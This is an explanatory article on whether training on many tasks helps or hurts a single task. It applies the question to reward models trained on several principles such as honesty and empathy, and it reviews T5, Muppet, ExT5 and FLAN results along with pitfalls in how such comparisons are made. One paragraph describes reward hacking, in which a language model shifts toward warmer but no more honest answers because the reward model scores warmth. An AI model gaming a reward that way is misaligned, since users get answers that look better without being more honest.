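# Does training on several tasks help or hurt each single task, and what does that say about training reward models on many principles?

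## The argument from multitask training to reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers, usually those of a language model such as a chatbot. Developers use the scores to train the language model further or to pick the best of several answers. The labels used to train a reward model often come from a list of principles, which are written criteria such as "prefer the more concise answer". Developers who have labels for the whole list sometimes need a model that judges by only one principle, and they have to decide whether training on the other labels would help or hurt that model. Some of those who train on all the labels defend the choice by analogy with multitask training, which means training one model on a mix of examples from several tasks.

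Suppose a team has 120,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, 10,000 for each of twelve principles, and needs a model that judges only honesty. It could train on just the 10,000 honesty comparisons or on all 120,000, most of which are about other principles. Some of the extra data should help, since a model that has learned to detect factual errors has learned some of what honesty requires. Other data could make the model worse at judging honesty. If a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, the answer that praises the plan may be labeled better for empathy, while the answer that predicts a loss is labeled better for honesty.

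In a similar real case, Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a separate model for each of a set of principles, including factuality, sycophancy, empathy and conciseness. The paper counts twelve principles but lists thirteen. Other researchers with similar lists have trained a single model on all of them.

### Fine-tuning and instruction tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. A specialist is a model fine-tuned on only one task or principle.

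In this literature, a task is a kind of input together with an instruction and a rule for what counts as a correct output. Translating a sentence into French and deciding whether a film review is favorable are two different tasks. In multitask training, the developer combines examples from several tasks into one training set and chooses the mixture weights, which are the shares of examples that come from each task. In the team's pooled data, honesty has a weight of one twelfth.

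Instruction tuning is multitask training in which every example includes a written instruction. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) applied it to a model they called FLAN. For each existing dataset they used, they wrote instructions such as "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" The analogy with reward models draws mainly on this work and its successors. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert traces the method to two lines of research. One recast every language task as text in and text out, so that a single model could handle them all. The other added explicit instructions and more tasks. Developers now also use "instruction tuning" more loosely, for the first round of fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a conversational assistant. The analogy relies on the older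 sense, with many distinct tasks and an instruction for each.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The most common kind of reward model is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. It is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt $x$, an answer that an annotator preferred and one that the annotator rejected. The annotator may be a person or another language model.

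To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a positive strength, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is the strength of $i$ divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

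$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. As Lambert shows step by step, this amounts to minimizing the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

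$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{preferred}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big).$$

The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one, and large when the rejected answer scores higher. If the scores are equal, the model in effect gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. Each training step changes the model to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the change is largest for the pairs where the preferred answer trails by the most.

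Two features of this loss matter for whether to train a reward model on one principle or many. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The loss also has no term for the annotator's reason, so a comparison made for honesty looks the same as one made for brevity unless the developer adds something to tell them apart.

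Other models that evaluate answers, called judges, are language models that give their verdict in text, as a choice, a rating or a category. The argument from multitask training also applies to judges, and some of its clearest statements come from work on them.

### Three ways to use labels from twelve principles

The team could pool its labels and train an unconditioned reward model, one that never receives the principle behind a label. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained such a model in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote sixteen principles about harmlessness, including one that begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" For each comparison, a language model received the conversation, the two answers and a randomly drawn principle, and its choice became the label. They then trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons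 for helpfulness.

This design suits a developer who wants one overall verdict, as Bai and colleagues did. Many of their sixteen principles were also close in meaning. The design suits the honesty team badly. Suppose nine of the twelve principles favor answer A and three, including honesty, favor answer B. With one label from each principle, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 9/12$, which puts A ahead by about 1.1 points. That ranking matches most of the principles but is wrong on honesty. More labels in the same proportions would not change it, because the input does not indicate when the score should be for honesty.

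A conditioned reward model receives the principle $p$ along with the prompt and the answer, so its score is $r(p, x, y)$ and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, x, \text{preferred}) - r(p, x, \text{rejected})\big).$$

A reward model that takes a principle as input can give the same answer a high score for empathy and a low one for honesty. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built such a model in *SALMON* and contrasted it with the stand-alone reward models of earlier work, including Constitutional AI. They also wrote a negative version of each principle. For each training example, they sampled several principles, turned some of them into their negatives, and took the label from whichever principle produced the strongest preference. A model trained on this data has to use the text of the principle, since the best answer under a principle can be the worst under its negative.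 The wording needs care, though. The positive version of "Concise" asks for an efficient and succinct answer, while the negative asks for one that avoids the question, which is closer to evasiveness than to wordiness.

Conditioned models also differ in how often they receive a single principle during training. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained reward models for code on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. About 65% of the training examples came with an instruction naming one criterion, 20% with an instruction listing all five, and 15% with no instruction. The resulting models can judge code overall or on a single criterion, depending on the instruction.

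Finally, the team could train one reward model per principle and combine the scores when it needs an overall score. Williams had a language model label each pair once per principle, telling it to choose by that principle "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i R_i$, where $R_i$ is the score from the model for principle $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Williams also tried taking the median and taking the lowest score, which judges an answer by the principle it does worst on. To judge honesty alone, the team would use only the honesty model, which is the same as having trained a specialist from the start.

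Paul and colleagues trained a conditioned model, an unconditioned one and a specialist for each criterion, so their work compares the team's options directly.

### The argument in numbered form

The case for training on all twelve principles and then judging by one has three premises:

1. Training on many tasks does not harm, and often improves, results on single tasks.
2. Judging by a principle is a task in the relevant sense.
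3. The conditions under which (1) holds are met in reward training.

Therefore a reward model trained on many principles can be used for one of them without loss, and perhaps with gain.

Published work usually contains only parts of this argument. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come close to the whole in *RewardAnything*. They liken reward models that follow principles to language models that follow instructions, and conclude that such a reward model removes the need to train a separate one for each set of preferences. They are mainly concerned with flexibility. A customer-service chatbot may need brief answers and a research assistant detailed ones, and collecting new labels for each is expensive. A model could be flexible in this way and still judge honesty somewhat worse than a model trained only on honesty, so the stronger claim that nothing is lost needs premise 1.

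Premise 1 is a generalization from experience with language tasks. Positive transfer is a gain on one task caused by training on others, and negative transfer, or interference, is a loss. The premise is that positive transfer is common and negative transfer is rare or negligible. The strength of this claim depends on the comparison, because "improves" can mean better than an untuned model or better than a specialist, a model trained on that task alone. The honesty team cares about the second comparison because it would otherwise build a specialist.

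For premise 2 to hold, principles must be tasks "in the relevant sense", which means they must share whatever it is about tasks that makes training on many of them harmless or useful. A developer can write a principle in the format of a task. The prompt and the two answers are the input, the principle is the instruction, and an output is correct if it matches the label. *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), a study of trained judges, counts tasks this way. One of its datasets has human ratings of the same answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the study treats each attribute as a separate task. But this is a choice about how to count, and it doesn't show that principles share the property that premise 2 requires.

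Many versions of the argument leave premise 3 unstated. Nobody thinks that every mixture of tasks helps every model, so premise 1 must come with conditions. Plausible conditions are that the model is large enough to learn everything in the mixture, that the tasks have something in common, that no task crowds out the others, and that the model receives an instruction identifying the task at hand. An unconditioned reward model fails the last condition by design, because it isn't told which principle to apply. The analogy with instruction tuning methods such as FLAN therefore supports conditioned reward models at best, not unconditioned ones.

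The conclusion could be true even if the argument fails. If judging by a principle turned out to be unlike a language task, a reward model trained on twelve principles might still judge honesty well. Directly comparing broadly trained reward models with ones trained on a single principle would settle the question better than any analogy. The analogy matters most when nobody has made those comparisons, as is usually the case for a team with a new list of principles.

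### What the team should do if the argument holds, and if it fails

If the argument holds, the honesty team should train one conditioned model on all 120,000 comparisons and give it the honesty principle whenever they use it. The team would then train and maintain one model instead of twelve. It could also manage with fewer honesty labels, which matters because checking whether an answer is true takes an annotator more work than seeing which of two answers is shorter. When the team later needs a thirteenth principle, it could add some labels for it to the mixture, or perhaps just write the principle down and see whether the existing model can apply it.

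If the argument fails, the team should spend its budget on honesty labels and train a reward model for honesty alone. Williams gives further reasons for keeping principles apart. A narrow principle is easier to define and label, a developer can inspect the score for each principle separately, and changing how much each principle counts does not require retraining. Using many models also takes fewer resources than it sounds, because each can be a small set of added weights on top of one shared language model. As a compromise, the team could train on all the principles first and then fine-tune on honesty.

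The argument might also hold for most principles but fail for honesty. The average score over twelve principles could rise while the honesty score fell, and a team that needs only honesty would then draw the wrong conclusion from the average.

Mistakes here can do serious harm because language models are trained on the reward model's scores. Suppose the broadly trained reward model is given the honesty principle but still adds a small bonus for warmth, which it learned from the empathy labels. This might lower its accuracy on a test set by a point or two. But a language model trained on those scores produces many answers and shifts toward whatever scores well, so the effect of the bonus can build up until its answers are warmer but no more honest. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

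## Four things that "helps a single task" can mean

According to premise 1, training on many tasks often improves results on single tasks. Researchers measure improvement by comparing two models, and they have chosen the two models in at least four ways. The same training data can help in one comparison and hurt in another.

Let A be the task of interest, and let $\mathrm{Acc}(D)$ be the accuracy on A of a model fine-tuned on the data $D$. The pretrained model and the test examples stay the same throughout. $A_n$ stands for $n$ training examples of A, and $O$ for examples of other tasks. A joint model learns A and the other tasks from one mixed training set. The four comparisons are:

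- (a) A model trained on other tasks only, against the untuned model: $\mathrm{Acc}(O) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{no data})$.
- (b) A joint model, against a specialist with the same A examples: $\mathrm{Acc}(A_n + O) - \mathrm{Acc}(A_n)$.
- (c) A joint model, against a specialist with the same total number of examples: $\mathrm{Acc}(A_m + O_{n-m}) - \mathrm{Acc}(A_n)$, where $m$ is smaller than $n$.
- (d) A model trained on many tasks and then on A, against one trained on A directly: $\mathrm{Acc}(O \rightarrow A_n) - \mathrm{Acc}(A_n)$. In practice the first stage sometimes includes examples of A too.

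### An invented example

All the scores in this table are invented. They are percentages of correct answers on A.

| Comparison | Model trained on other tasks | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Other tasks only: 68 | Untuned model: 60 | +8 |
| (b) | 10,000 A examples plus 90,000 others: 82 | Specialist on 10,000 A examples: 80 | +2 |
| (c) | 1,000 A examples plus 9,000 others: 74 | Specialist on 10,000 A examples: 80 | −6 |
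| (d) | Many tasks, then 10,000 A examples: 84 | Specialist on 10,000 A examples: 80 | +4 |

A researcher could truthfully report any one of these rows. A reader who saw only the +8 would conclude that the other tasks help, but the model that gained 8 points is still 12 points worse than the specialist.

The effects in (b) and (c) have opposite signs because the other tasks' examples are an addition in (b) and a replacement in (c). Adding and subtracting the score of a specialist with only 1,000 A examples splits (c) into two parts:

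$$\big[\mathrm{Acc}(A_{1000} + O_{9000}) - \mathrm{Acc}(A_{1000})\big] - \big[\mathrm{Acc}(A_{10000}) - \mathrm{Acc}(A_{1000})\big]$$

The first bracket is comparison (b) with 1,000 A examples. The second is the value of the 9,000 A examples missing from the joint model's training data. If the small specialist scored 70, the other tasks would add 4 points and the missing A examples would subtract 10, for a total of −6. A negative result in (c) therefore doesn't prove negative transfer, because the other tasks may have helped, but less than the A examples they replaced.

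### Which comparison a developer needs

Comparison (a) is for a developer who has no labels for A and must choose between an untuned model and one tuned on something else. The effect of such tuning can be small or even negative. *A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) reports that training a model on seven other task types raised its accuracy on multi-step questions from 20% to 22%. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), Laskar, Fu and TN of the software company Dialpad fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B only on chatbot responses. Its score fell from 49.0 to 18.1 on question answering and from 38.2 to 14.4 on summarizing dialogues. Both scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a change of style may explain part of the drop.

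A developer who already has labels for A and for other tasks needs to know (b). The argument's conclusion also depends on (b), since "without loss" means that (b) is not negative.

Whether (b) is positive or negative can depend on how many A examples there are. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models Are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained specialist LLaMA models on mathematics, code or general conversation, and joint models on all three. The 7-billion-parameter joint model beat the specialists with 1/256 of the data but lost to them with all of it. Newer models show smaller differences. Laskar and colleagues compared joint models with specialists for thirteen models on two sets of four customer-support tasks. On the public set, specialists led by 1.2 points on average and by at most 2.8. On the company's own set, the joint and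 specialist versions were within 2.5 points of each other for twelve of the thirteen models.

In the Dialpad experiments, joint training did not reliably beat single-task training when data was scarce. One task, answering questions from a company's help pages, had only 200 training examples, and the joint model did worse than the specialist for five of the seven models with detailed results. For six of the seven, the specialist did worse than the untuned model, perhaps because the training examples were simulated and the test examples were written by experts. A joint model can then beat the specialist and still be worse than the untuned model, so a developer should also check the untuned model's score.

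Comparison (c) is for a developer who has not yet paid for labels, or who can run only a fixed amount of training. In Jung and Jung (2026), *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, training on one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and training on three worked best with larger ones. This is compatible with the gains Dong and colleagues found at 1/256 of the data, because Dong and colleagues added examples of other tasks, while Jung and Jung divided a fixed total of examples among the tasks.

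A developer choosing a starting model to fine-tune on A needs (d). Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, found that this effect can be positive, using Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5 model. Results of type (a) are a poor guide to (d), because a model's rank often changes after fine-tuning. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training set. Average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after.

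### The same comparisons for a judge of honesty

For the team with twelve principles, task A is judging honesty. Accuracy is the share of held-out honesty comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher.

In (a), the team would train a conditioned reward model on the 110,000 comparisons for the other eleven principles and then give it the honesty principle. Before any training, a reward model's accuracy is about 50% because its scoring layer is new, so almost any training would beat that baseline. A more useful baseline is the underlying language model, asked in text which answer is more honest.

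In (b), the team compares a conditioned model trained on all 120,000 comparisons with a specialist trained on the 10,000 for honesty. In (c), the specialist is the same, but the joint model gets only 10,000 comparisons in total, about 833 of them for honesty. In (d), the team trains a model on the broad mixture and then on the honesty comparisons, and compares it with a model trained only on the honesty comparisons.

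Since this team already has its labels, it should look at comparisons (b) and (d), and use the specialist if both are negative. Comparison (c) would have mattered earlier, when the team was deciding which labels to buy. The team should then have matched the two models on labeling cost rather than number of examples, since honesty labels cost more. Comparison (a) will matter if the team adds a thirteenth principle and has no labels for it.

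### How an average hides a loss

Studies with many tasks often report one average. For their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, Laskar and colleagues obtained these scores on the company's own tasks:

| Task | Specialist | Joint model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing follow-up actions | 54.0 | 57.1 | +3.1 |
| Classifying a call's outcome | 73.3 | 67.6 | −5.7 |
| Summarizing a meeting | 62.7 | 64.2 | +1.5 |
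| Classifying a call's purpose | 47.0 | 52.5 | +5.5 |
| Average | 59.3 | 60.4 | +1.1 |

The joint model has the better average, but a developer who only needs to classify call outcomes would want the specialist. The loss of 5.7 points is 18 of the 315 test calls, which could partly be chance. For the next larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, joint training cut accuracy on call outcomes from 76.2 to 54.6, too large a drop to plausibly be chance, while the average over the four tasks fell by only 6.5 points. Joint training doesn't always hurt this task, since the newer and larger Qwen3.5-9B went from 84.4 to 85.7.

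A common summary score, defined in *Multi-Task Learning for Visual Scene Understanding* (2022), averages the relative changes. For $T$ tasks on which higher scores are better, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\text{joint}_i - \text{specialist}_i}{\text{specialist}_i}.$$

For the table above, $\Delta$ is +3.0%, which makes joint training look even better. The task that got worse had the highest score to begin with, so its loss is smaller in relative terms.

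Any average also depends on how much weight each task gets. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared training methods for a model that translates English into French and Chinese. The best method changed with the weight given to each language. For a judge of honesty, the right weight is 1 for honesty and 0 for everything else. If joint training raised accuracy by one point on each of the other eleven principles and lowered it by six on honesty, the plain average would still rise by about 0.4 points.

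*Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026), a study of models that monitor a fusion experiment, uses a stricter rule. A multitask model has negative transfer if it scores below the specialist on any task. By that rule, the ten best conventional multitask models all had negative transfer, although each also beat the specialist on at least one task.

### How an unequal comparison fakes a gain

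In the invented example, the joint model in (b) trains on 100,000 examples and the specialist on 10,000, so one pass over the data gives the joint model ten times as many training steps. If the specialist was still improving when its training stopped, a few more passes over the A examples might have raised its score by the same two points. *NTKMTL* (2025) reports that the standard settings for an existing benchmark of eleven tasks left both single-task and multitask models undertrained, and that both scored higher once the batch size and learning-rate schedule changed. A fairer method is to train each model until its score on separate validation examples stops rising.

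In (d), the first stage is extra training that the baseline never gets. The same amount of further training on ordinary text might also have helped, so a researcher can't tell from this comparison alone whether the gain came from the other tasks. This doesn't matter to a developer who can download the multitask model for free.

The models can also differ in how many weights training can change. Developers often fine-tune a model by adding a small set of weights called a LoRA adapter, whose size depends on a number called its rank. In *OpenTSLM TeeMoE* (2026), a study of models for time series, three specialists had adapters of rank 4, 16 and 32. A joint adapter of rank 52 would match their total size, but it would give the rank-4 task thirteen times as many weights to train as its specialist had. The study used rank 32 for its joint model and kept the training examples and the number of passes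 through them the same.

Unequal tuning is harder to spot. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the best value differs between methods. Xin and colleagues simulated researchers who try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Changing which three they tried moved the best result six to seven times as much as rerunning the training with different random seeds. Repeating an experiment with several seeds therefore does not rule out a gain that comes from luckier settings. The problem is still common. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 papers on LoRA and its variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned ten of the methods properly, all reached peak scores within 1–2% of one another. Laskar and colleagues found effects of about that size in most of their type (b) comparisons.

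One safeguard is to tune the single-task baselines more than the multitask model. *A Study of Autoregressive Decoders for Multi-Tasking in Computer Vision* (2023) did this, using considerably more time and computing power on the baselines. This makes a gain for the multitask model more convincing, though a loss is less so.

Finally, a model may already have trained on the target task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of pretraining, the newer ones scored 7 points higher on MMLU (exam questions) and 19 points higher on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). When every model was then fine-tuned on the same task-specific data, both gaps shrank to half a point. They also created such a gap by fine-tuning only some of the older models, and removed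 it by fine-tuning all of them. A multitask model whose training mixture contained something close to A could similarly show a large gain in (a) and almost none in (d). Equal fine-tuning is an imperfect correction, though. For reasoning tasks, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that the outcome depends heavily on which training set the researchers pick.

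Researchers who want to measure transfer in (a) therefore have to search the training data for A itself. *Task Contamination* (2023) did this for Vicuna and Alpaca, two early chatbots built on LLaMA. Vicuna's fine-tuning data included 33 examples of a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna beat LLaMA on that task by 10.6%. Alpaca's data included none, and Alpaca beat LLaMA by 3.1%. The two chatbots also differed in other ways, so the 33 examples may not explain the whole gap between them.

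*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) distinguishes practice on a related task from having seen the test questions, then describes a search of about six million examples for exact copies, shared runs of 13 tokens and paraphrases. The honesty team has to be especially careful about such overlap because one pair of answers can carry a label for each of the twelve principles. If the team splits its labels at random between training and test, many pairs in the honesty test set will also be in the training data under factuality or sycophancy, often with the same answer preferred. The joint model would have seen those pairs and the specialist would not, so (b) could be positive without any improvement in judging honesty. To prevent this, the team should set aside whole prompts for testing, with all their answers and labels, before it trains either model.

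## What the FLAN experiments found

Support for premise 1 comes mainly from experiments that researchers at Google and Facebook ran between 2019 and 2023, although the earliest of these were evidence against it.

### Multitask training before FLAN

T5 is a Google language model that treats every task as text in and text out, so multitask training only requires mixing datasets. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, tested whether one jointly trained T5 could match separately fine-tuned copies. Their datasets differed so much in size that the largest would have crowded out the rest. They therefore put a cap on size when setting the mixture weights. If dataset $m$ has $e_m$ examples and the cap is $K$, its share of the mixture is

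$$r_m = \frac{\min(e_m, K)}{\sum_n \min(e_n, K)}.$$

With a cap of 3,000, a dataset with a million examples gets the same share as one with 3,000 and ten times the share of one with 300.

The table shows their results with a cap of 524,288. The scores use different measures for different tasks, but higher is always better.

| Task | Specialist | Joint model | Joint model, then fine-tuned on the task |
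|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 80.88 | 79.78 | 80.26 |
| Summarizing news | 19.24 | 19.24 | 19.12 |
| English to German | 26.98 | 25.21 | 27.08 |
| English to French | 39.82 | 36.30 | 39.80 |
| English to Romanian | 27.65 | 27.76 | 28.07 |

In comparison (b), between the joint model and the specialist, the joint model did worse on three of the five tasks. Other caps gave similar results, and giving every dataset an equal share was much worse. Raffel and colleagues also gave the joint model an advantage by letting it use a different saved version for each task, which a developer who deploys a single model can't do.

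In comparison (d), between the last column and the specialist, the differences are close to zero. All the models had the same amount of training before the final fine-tuning, so the multitask stage replaced ordinary pretraining instead of adding to it. The evidence in 2019, then, was that multitask training as a first stage neither helped nor hurt much.

Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues argued in *Muppet* (2021) that earlier mixtures had contained too few tasks. They trained two existing models, RoBERTa and BART, on 46 datasets with 4.8 million examples before fine-tuning them on each target task. This is again comparison (d).

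One experiment measured the effect of the number of datasets by training seven versions of RoBERTa, on anywhere from 10 datasets to the full collection, and then fine-tuning each version on five tasks. With fewer than about 15 datasets, the multitask stage usually lowered the final score. Past a turning point of between 10 and 25 datasets, depending on the task, adding more datasets raised it. The exception was RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where even the smallest mixture helped. Earlier work had already found that RTE benefits from training on MNLI, a much larger dataset of the same kind.

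If principles behaved like these datasets, a team with twelve principles would be near the bottom of the range, where the extra stage tended to hurt. Fewer principles than datasets might be enough for the stage to help, because principles all share one format, while the Facebook mixture combined summarization, classification and question answering.

The full mixture also affected tasks unevenly. The smaller RoBERTa model's score rose from 78.7 to 87.8 on RTE, but only from 87.6 to 88.1 on MNLI, and stayed at 91.9 on detecting duplicate questions. Aghajanyan and colleagues saw the largest gains on small datasets. BART's scores fell on all three commonsense tasks, including from 84.1 to 75.9 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage.

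Later that year, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *ExT5*, mixed 107 tasks into T5's pretraining from the start. After fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that were also in the mixture, their model beat T5 by 3.8 points at the smallest size. The gain shrank to 2.0, 0.7 and 0.4 points at the three larger sizes, perhaps partly because T5 already scored 90.2 at the largest. On tasks outside the mixture, the gain varied widely. At the smallest size, the score on science questions rose from 26.5 to 36.4, while the score on English-to-German translation went from 28.30 to 28.32. Aribandi and colleagues suggest that the many question-answering tasks in the mixture explain the science gain.

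They also tried to choose the tasks more carefully, but this worked less well than training on all 107. A model trained on 48 tasks, from the families that had helped others most in small joint-training runs, scored 76.4 on SuperGLUE. Models trained on random sets of 55 tasks averaged 77.0, the model trained on all 107 scored 79.9, and plain T5 scored 76.1.

Those small runs tested (b), and the results were less favorable. Aribandi and colleagues took eight families of tasks, with three datasets in each, and trained one joint model on each pair of families for 200,000 steps. This gave 56 results, one for each family in each pair. Because a joint model trains on each family for half its steps, they compared it with single-family models trained for 100,000 and 200,000 steps. The joint model did worse than the 100,000-step model in 21 of the 56 cases and worse than the 200,000-step model in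 38.

This choice matters a lot for answering factual questions from memory. Training on that family alone gave a score of 14.7 after 100,000 steps and 20.0 after 200,000, so the model had not finished learning at 100,000 steps. Training for 200,000 steps shared with commonsense tasks gave 16.5, which looks like positive transfer only when compared with the 100,000-step score.

With the same kind of model and many of the same tasks, joint training often did worse than separate training, while broad training followed by fine-tuning did better. Positive results in (d) are therefore weak evidence about (b).

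### FLAN and tasks the model had never seen

In the 2021 FLAN experiments, Wei and colleagues tried to improve results on tasks that a developer has no labels for. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters of similar tasks and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for instance by having the model write a film review instead of classifying one.

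To make sure that a test task was new to the model, the researchers held out its entire cluster and trained a separate model on the rest. For example, before testing whether FLAN could tell if one sentence follows from another, they removed every dataset of that kind, along with the paraphrase datasets, which were too similar. This was stricter than holding out only the test dataset, which would have let the model train on similar ones.

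The model had 137 billion parameters, and instruction tuning took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining. The table gives some of the results. The untuned model and FLAN received no worked examples in the prompt, and FLAN's scores are averages over several wordings of the instruction. The last column gives scores for other models that were fine-tuned on the task itself.

| Held-out task | Untuned model | FLAN | Fine-tuned model |
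|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 73.3 | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| The same, with adversarial examples (ANLI, round 1) | 39.6 | 47.7 | 57.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 81.0 | 80.2 | 91.2 |
| Elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) | 41.8 | 77.4 | 85.4 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 42.0 | 61.7 | 81.1 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 21.9 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

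Comparison (a) is between FLAN and the untuned model. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) reports that instruction tuning improved results on 21 of the 25 evaluation datasets. FLAN also beat GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI, on 20 of the 25 when neither was given worked examples.

The fine-tuned models in the last column differ from FLAN in size as well as training, since they were T5 with 11 billion parameters and, for ANLI, the much smaller BERT-large. The column does show that labels for a task were usually still useful, and Wei and colleagues say that fine-tuned models beat FLAN on most datasets. The exception in the table is trivia, which depends on how many facts a model remembers and so favors FLAN, the larger model. The untuned model scored 63.3 on trivia when its prompt included a few worked examples, so it probably knew most of the answers already, and instruction tuning mainly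 got it to give them when asked.

Instruction tuning helped least on tasks where an instruction adds little. Wei and colleagues tested seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks in which the model finishes a sentence or paragraph, which is what pretraining teaches. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of them.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues held out three clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. Average accuracy on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not leveled off at seven. They added the clusters in a fixed order, from most datasets to fewest, so the experiment can't show which clusters helped most.

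The other experiment varied model size from 422 million to 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning improved held-in tasks at every size. On held-out tasks it helped the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, and hurt the three with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks left small models too little capacity for new tasks.

Later results show that small size alone doesn't cause this loss. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists scores on the MMLU exam questions for models tuned on FLAN's larger 2022 successor. Instruction tuning raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM on high-school psychology from 25.0% to 68.3%, though its score on high-school mathematics stayed at 17.2%. The 3-billion-parameter T5 went from 15.0% to 78.3% in psychology. Guessing among four choices gives 25%, so before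 tuning these small models did no better than chance and had a lot to gain from learning to answer the questions at all.

### The ingredients of the 2022 mixture

Longpre and colleagues combined the 2021 FLAN datasets with two other public collections and some dialogue, programming and reasoning tasks, 1,836 tasks in total. Flan-T5 is T5 fine-tuned on this collection. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed one at a time and retrained the 3-billion-parameter version.

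Each cell in the table gives the zero-shot score, for prompts with only an instruction, followed by the few-shot score, for prompts that also include a few worked examples. The held-in score is an average over eight tasks. MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, were held out.

| Training mixture | Held-in tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
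| Without input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 / 62.2 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning examples | 73.3 / 73.2 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| Without mixture balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |

Input inversion reverses a task by giving the model the answer and having it write the question. It made almost no difference to the held-in tasks but added 8.6 points to zero-shot MMLU and 11.2 to few-shot MMLU. A developer who looked only at held-in tasks would have dropped it as useless, which would have been the right decision if the model was needed only for those tasks.

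Training on zero-shot and few-shot prompts together mostly improved results on both, though Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off, especially in a small model. Making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot clearly improved zero-shot results, and adding 10% or more zero-shot prompts improved few-shot results. The best share of few-shot prompts was anywhere between 10% and 90%. However, zero-shot results on BIG-Bench Hard were 1.4 points higher without few-shot training. In the abstract of the conference version, Longpre and colleagues describe the results of mixing as "equivalent or stronger" in all settings, whereas they wrote only "stronger" in the earlier version.

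Mixture balancing means choosing each source's share of the training data instead of leaving the shares as they are. Removing it lowered every score in the table and the scores on step-by-step reasoning tasks. Longpre and colleagues started with equal shares for six sources and left out one source at a time. They then used the results and their own judgment to choose the final shares.

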